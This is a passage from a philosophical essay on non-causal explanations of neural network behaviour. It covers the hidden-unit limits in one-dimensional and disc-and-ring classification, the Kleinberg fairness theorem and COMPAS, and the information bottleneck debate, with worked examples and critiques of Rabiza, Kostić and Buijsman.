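In both cases the score for 0 lies between the scores for −0.8 and 0.8. If those two scores fall on the same side of the threshold, the score for 0 does too. The network must get at least one of the three inputs wrong, because the correct class changes twice along the line and the score can cross the threshold only once.

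Two units in one layer are enough. Olah has one unit switch on at about −1/2 and the other at about 1/2, and the answer is *A* when only the first is on. With sigmoid units we can write

$$h_1=\sigma\big(20(x+\tfrac12)\big),\qquad h_2=\sigma\big(20(x-\tfrac12)\big),$$

and answer *A* when *h*₁ − *h*₂ is above 0.5.

| *x* | Correct class | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₁ − *h*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | *B* | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
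| −1/3 | *A* | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 0 | *A* | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | *A* | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | *B* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If we plot *h*₁ against *h*₂, the line of inputs becomes a path that runs along one side of a square, around the corner and up the next side. Class *A* sits at the corner, where a single straight cut can separate it from both ends. *Origami in N dimensions* (2022) argues that folding data into unused dimensions in this way is the main way feed-forward networks separate classes.

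In two dimensions, Olah takes *A* to be a disc and *B* a ring around it, and claims that a network needs a layer of at least three units to separate them. His proof considers layers of two tanh units, which behave much like sigmoid units. If a layer's weights can be inverted, the layer only stretches and squeezes the plane, so the ring still surrounds the disc and no straight line can separate them. If the weights can't be inverted, the layer flattens the plane onto a line or a point and mixes some of *A* with some of *B*. The proof doesn't cover ReLU units, because they can merge different inputs. The argument about monotone functions covers both kinds of unit.

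### What one has to add to the unit count

To fit the example to Kostić's conditions, Rabiza says that the network has one hidden unit and fails to classify the data accurately, and that it would succeed with two or more. The last claim is too strong, because two units make success possible but training may not find the right weights. If both units rise with *x* and the output adds them with positive weights, the score is monotone, as it is with one unit, and the network still fails. Olah shows a network with several hidden layers failing to separate two tightly entangled spirals, and remarks that a separation can be possible in principle but very hard to achieve. Having two units therefore does not explain why a network succeeds, even though having only one explains why a network fails.

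"Fails" also has to mean "makes some mistakes", because a network that fails can still classify most inputs correctly. If the inputs are spread evenly over the two classes, a one-unit network can get 75 per cent right by cutting the line at a point between *A* and the right-hand part of *B*. Olah's two-unit network reached 80 per cent on the disc and ring.

Rabiza infers from the two datasets a more general rule, that *n*-dimensional data of this kind need *n* + 1 hidden units. Other arrangements of data can need fewer units or more. One unit would be enough if all of *A* lay to the left of all of *B* on a line, or if the two groups lay on either side of a straight line in a plane. But *n* + 1 units, which is two for data on a line, are not enough if the data form five blocks that alternate between *A* and *B*. With two ReLU units in a single hidden layer, the score has at most two bends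 and therefore at most three straight stretches. Each stretch can cross the threshold only once, but the five blocks require four crossings.

The impossibility also depends on what the unit computes. A single unit that returned |*x*| would solve the problem, since *A* is where |*x*| is less than 1/2. Rabiza limits his claim to monotone units, so this example doesn't refute it, but a full explanation has to mention the restriction.

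The wiring matters as well. Rabiza says that in so simple a setting no alternative pathway could do the same job. But a direct connection from the input to the output makes one ordinary ReLU unit sufficient. The score

$$f(x)=x+\tfrac12-12\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac12\right)$$

is negative on the left-hand part of *B*, positive on *A*, and negative again on the right-hand part of *B*. Many modern networks contain such bypasses. This correction helps the idea of topological explanation more than it hurts it, because the pattern of connections turns out to matter as well as the number of units.

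It is less clear how much these limits explain about large networks. Rabiza recommends topological explanations partly because networks with billions of weights are hard to break down into parts. But such networks also have wide layers, and Olah notes that his examples are difficult only because the networks are so narrow. He doubts that images of dogs are completely surrounded by images of cats, though he accepts that real data might be tangled in subtler ways.

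### Adding a unit as an intervention

An interventionist may regard an explanation that cites a network's size as entirely causal. An engineer can add a unit, retrain the network and see that the mistakes disappear, which is how one would show that the number of units is a cause.

The closest comparison in the literature is the bridges of Königsberg. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Woodward distinguishes factors that nobody could change, such as the number of dimensions of space, from factors that people can change but whose connection with the outcome is mathematical. The layout of the bridges is in the second group. The city could have built another bridge to make possible a walk that crosses each bridge exactly once, but whether a layout allows such a walk follows from a theorem. On this view, an explanation can be non-causal even if someone could manipulate everything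 it mentions. The explanation of the one-unit network's failure fits this description well.

Michael Strevens holds that the explanation in the bridge case is still causal, because the mathematics only represents a structure that limits causal processes, such as people walking. According to the encyclopedia, this account may not work for the mother with 23 strawberries, because the fact that 23 can't be divided evenly by three does not seem to come from a structure acting on a process. The bridge case seems closer to a network running on a chip, while the strawberry case seems closer to the function the network computes.

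Kostić discusses a related argument by Ross, who holds that a wiring pattern is causal when its connections stand for causal interactions that people can intervene on, as in a diagram of signals within a cell. Buijsman disagrees with Geiger, Harding and Icard about whether the connections in a neural network stand for such interactions.

Adding a unit is not an intervention in causal abstraction's sense, because the number of units determines which variables the network's causal model has and is not itself one of them. To treat the number of units as a cause, we need a larger model in which an engineer's choices affect training and training affects accuracy. In that model, her choice of one unit can be a cause of the failure. The theorem then explains why no weights would have worked with one unit. She could not have established this by experiment, because she can try only some of the infinitely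 many possible weights.

### Rabiza's replies, and a loop among filters

Rabiza considers two objections. The first is that most research presented as topological has found only correlations, and he largely agrees. In one study he describes, Stier and Granitzer trained 10,000 randomly wired networks to recognise handwritten digits, and those with a more varied mix of short and long paths tended to be more accurate. He thinks a causal or functional argument can make such a correlation more convincing. In this case, the argument is that short paths help signals travel during training and long ones allow more processing. He adds that changing one topological feature usually changes several others, which makes it hard to test one in isolation. He calls most of the cases "candidate explanations" and accepts that they don't yet meet Kostić's third condition.

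The other objection is that these explanations are really mechanistic. Rabiza replies that even where causes play a part, the topology explains the result, and that mechanistic, topological and mixed explanations suit different questions. Kostić and Khalifa (2023), in *Decoupling Topological Explanations from Mechanisms*, likewise accept that some topological explanations are mechanistic but argue that others are not. One of Rabiza's reasons for denying that topological properties are productive causes is that they do not precede what they explain. This reason fits his own example badly, because an engineer fixes the number of hidden units before training starts, and the failure comes afterwards.

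Among the cases he reviews, the best experimental evidence comes from Gabrielsson and Carlsson's work on image-recognition networks. The first layer of such a network has filters, small grids of weights that the network slides across the image to detect simple patterns. They treated each filter as a point in space and found that the points tended to form a loop. The filters around the loop detect edges at every angle. Networks with clearer loops tended to do better on new data.

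They then trained networks on handwritten digits, varying only the first layer. Its filters formed an ideal loop in one network, were random in another, and were learned freely during training in the third. On photographs of house numbers, the network with the ideal loop was substantially more accurate than the other two. Rabiza concludes that adding the loop is enough to improve performance, although nobody tested what happens when a network loses a loop it has already learned.

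The experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of topology, because putting in an ideal loop also puts in clean edge detectors, which might help by themselves. A loop of filters that detected something useless would have the same topology, and a few edge detectors at well-chosen angles might work almost as well without forming a loop. Comparing those two arrangements would show whether the shape matters or only what the filters detect. The result is also ordinary causal evidence, obtained by changing something and measuring the effect, unlike the proof that one unit must fail.

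### A limit that holds for any way of scoring people

Buijsman discusses explanations by constraint, a category he takes from Lange, in which a mathematical fact restricts what any system of a certain kind can do. One of his examples is a fairness theorem from *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016). The paper considers any procedure that estimates how likely people are to have some property, such as carrying a disease, and states three conditions for treating two groups fairly.

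- Calibration requires that the scores mean what they appear to mean within each group. Of the women who receive a score of 30 per cent, for instance, 30 per cent should be carriers, and the same for men.
- Balance for the positive class requires that carriers in both groups receive the same average score.
- Balance for the negative class requires the same for people who are not carriers.

Buijsman's summary replaces calibration with an equal chance of a positive prediction in both groups, but Kleinberg and colleagues treat that as a separate requirement. They prove that a procedure can meet all three of their conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the property is equally common in both groups.

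A little algebra shows why. Let *p* be the share of carriers in a group, *y* the average score of carriers and *z* the average score of everyone else. Calibration implies that the average score in the whole group equals the share of carriers, so

$$p\,y+(1-p)\,z=p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad (1-p)\,z=p\,(1-y).$$

The two balance conditions require *y* and *z* to be the same for both groups. But if *p* differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when *z* is 0 and *y* is 1, which is perfect prediction.

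Suppose that 20 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men are carriers, and that a calibrated test gives carriers of both sexes an average score of 60 per cent. The equation then gives an average of 10 per cent for women who are not carriers and about 4.4 per cent for men who are not. To equalise those two figures, a developer would have to give up either calibration or the equal average scores for carriers.

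The theorem helps explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will be arrested again. Critics pointed out that Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to receive a mistakenly high score. Others replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both observations can be correct. When arrest rates differ between the groups and prediction is imperfect, neither a redesigned tool nor judges working without a computer could satisfy both sides.

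This limit does not depend on a network's size or the steps of its calculation, so an interchange experiment could neither discover nor remove it. Buijsman suggests that things would presumably have been different without the constraint, but that means imagining that a theorem is false. As with Kostić's infection, it is easier to imagine a different population. If the two groups had contained the same share of carriers, some procedure could have met all three conditions, for instance by giving everybody the same score. However, that procedure would be useless for finding carriers.

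### Compression as an explanation of generalisation

Buijsman's other example concerns the long-standing puzzle of why many networks do well on new data even though they have far more weights than they would need to memorise their training data. The information bottleneck theory, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby applied to deep networks in 2017, explains this by a trade-off between keeping information about the input and predicting the output. They reported that training has two phases, in which the network first stores more and more information about its inputs, then discards much of it while keeping what it needs for prediction. Once a network has discarded the irrelevant details of its training examples, it cannot rely on those details when it makes predictions on new data.

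Buijsman treats this as an explanation by constraint, because every method of prediction faces the trade-off, and also as a counterfactual explanation, because without the second phase the network would have memorised more. The trade-off is mathematical, but it doesn't imply that training will lead a network to a good compromise. Experiments can refute the claim that it does.

In 2018, Andrew Saxe and colleagues challenged the claim that neural networks generalise well because they go through a compression phase in training, when their layers lose information about the input. They found this phase in networks with tanh units, whose output levels off at both ends, but not in networks with ReLU units. They also found that some networks generalised well without compressing, while others compressed but didn't generalise well.

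It is also unclear what "discarding information" means. Olah argues that a tanh layer with invertible weights and the same width as its input never maps two different inputs to the same output, so strictly speaking it discards nothing. Information is lost only when researchers round the activations or add noise, and the amount lost depends on how they do so. Researchers still disagree about whether compression explains generalisation, so the theory is a weaker example of explanation by constraint than the fairness theorem.

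### Why some outcome is impossible and why this one occurred

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that non-causal explanations often show why something is possible or impossible, while causal ones typically take a range of outcomes as possible and show why one of them occurred. The examples here mostly follow that pattern. The theorem about one hidden unit explains why every such network makes a mistake, but a network that cuts the line at 1/2 makes its mistakes on the left, and one that cuts it at −1/2 makes them on the right. To find out why a particular network misclassifies −0.8, we have to look at its weights. Similarly, the fairness theorem implies that an imperfect test will break one of the three conditions when the groups differ, but it doesn't determine which one.

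Causal abstraction is more useful for the network with two units. The high-level model of this network has two checks, whether *x* is above −1/2 and whether it is above 1/2. If we run the network on 0 but replace *h*₂ with its value from a run on 0.8, the answer changes from *A* to *B*, as the model predicts. The experiment helps to show how this network succeeds, but it does not show that a network with one unit would fail.

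A limit does occasionally explain a single output. Suppose we know that a network with one hidden unit correctly puts 0 in class *A* and 0.8 in class *B*. Its score can cross the threshold only once, and it does so between those two inputs, so the network must put −0.8 in class *A*. We can therefore explain that mistake without looking at the network's weights.
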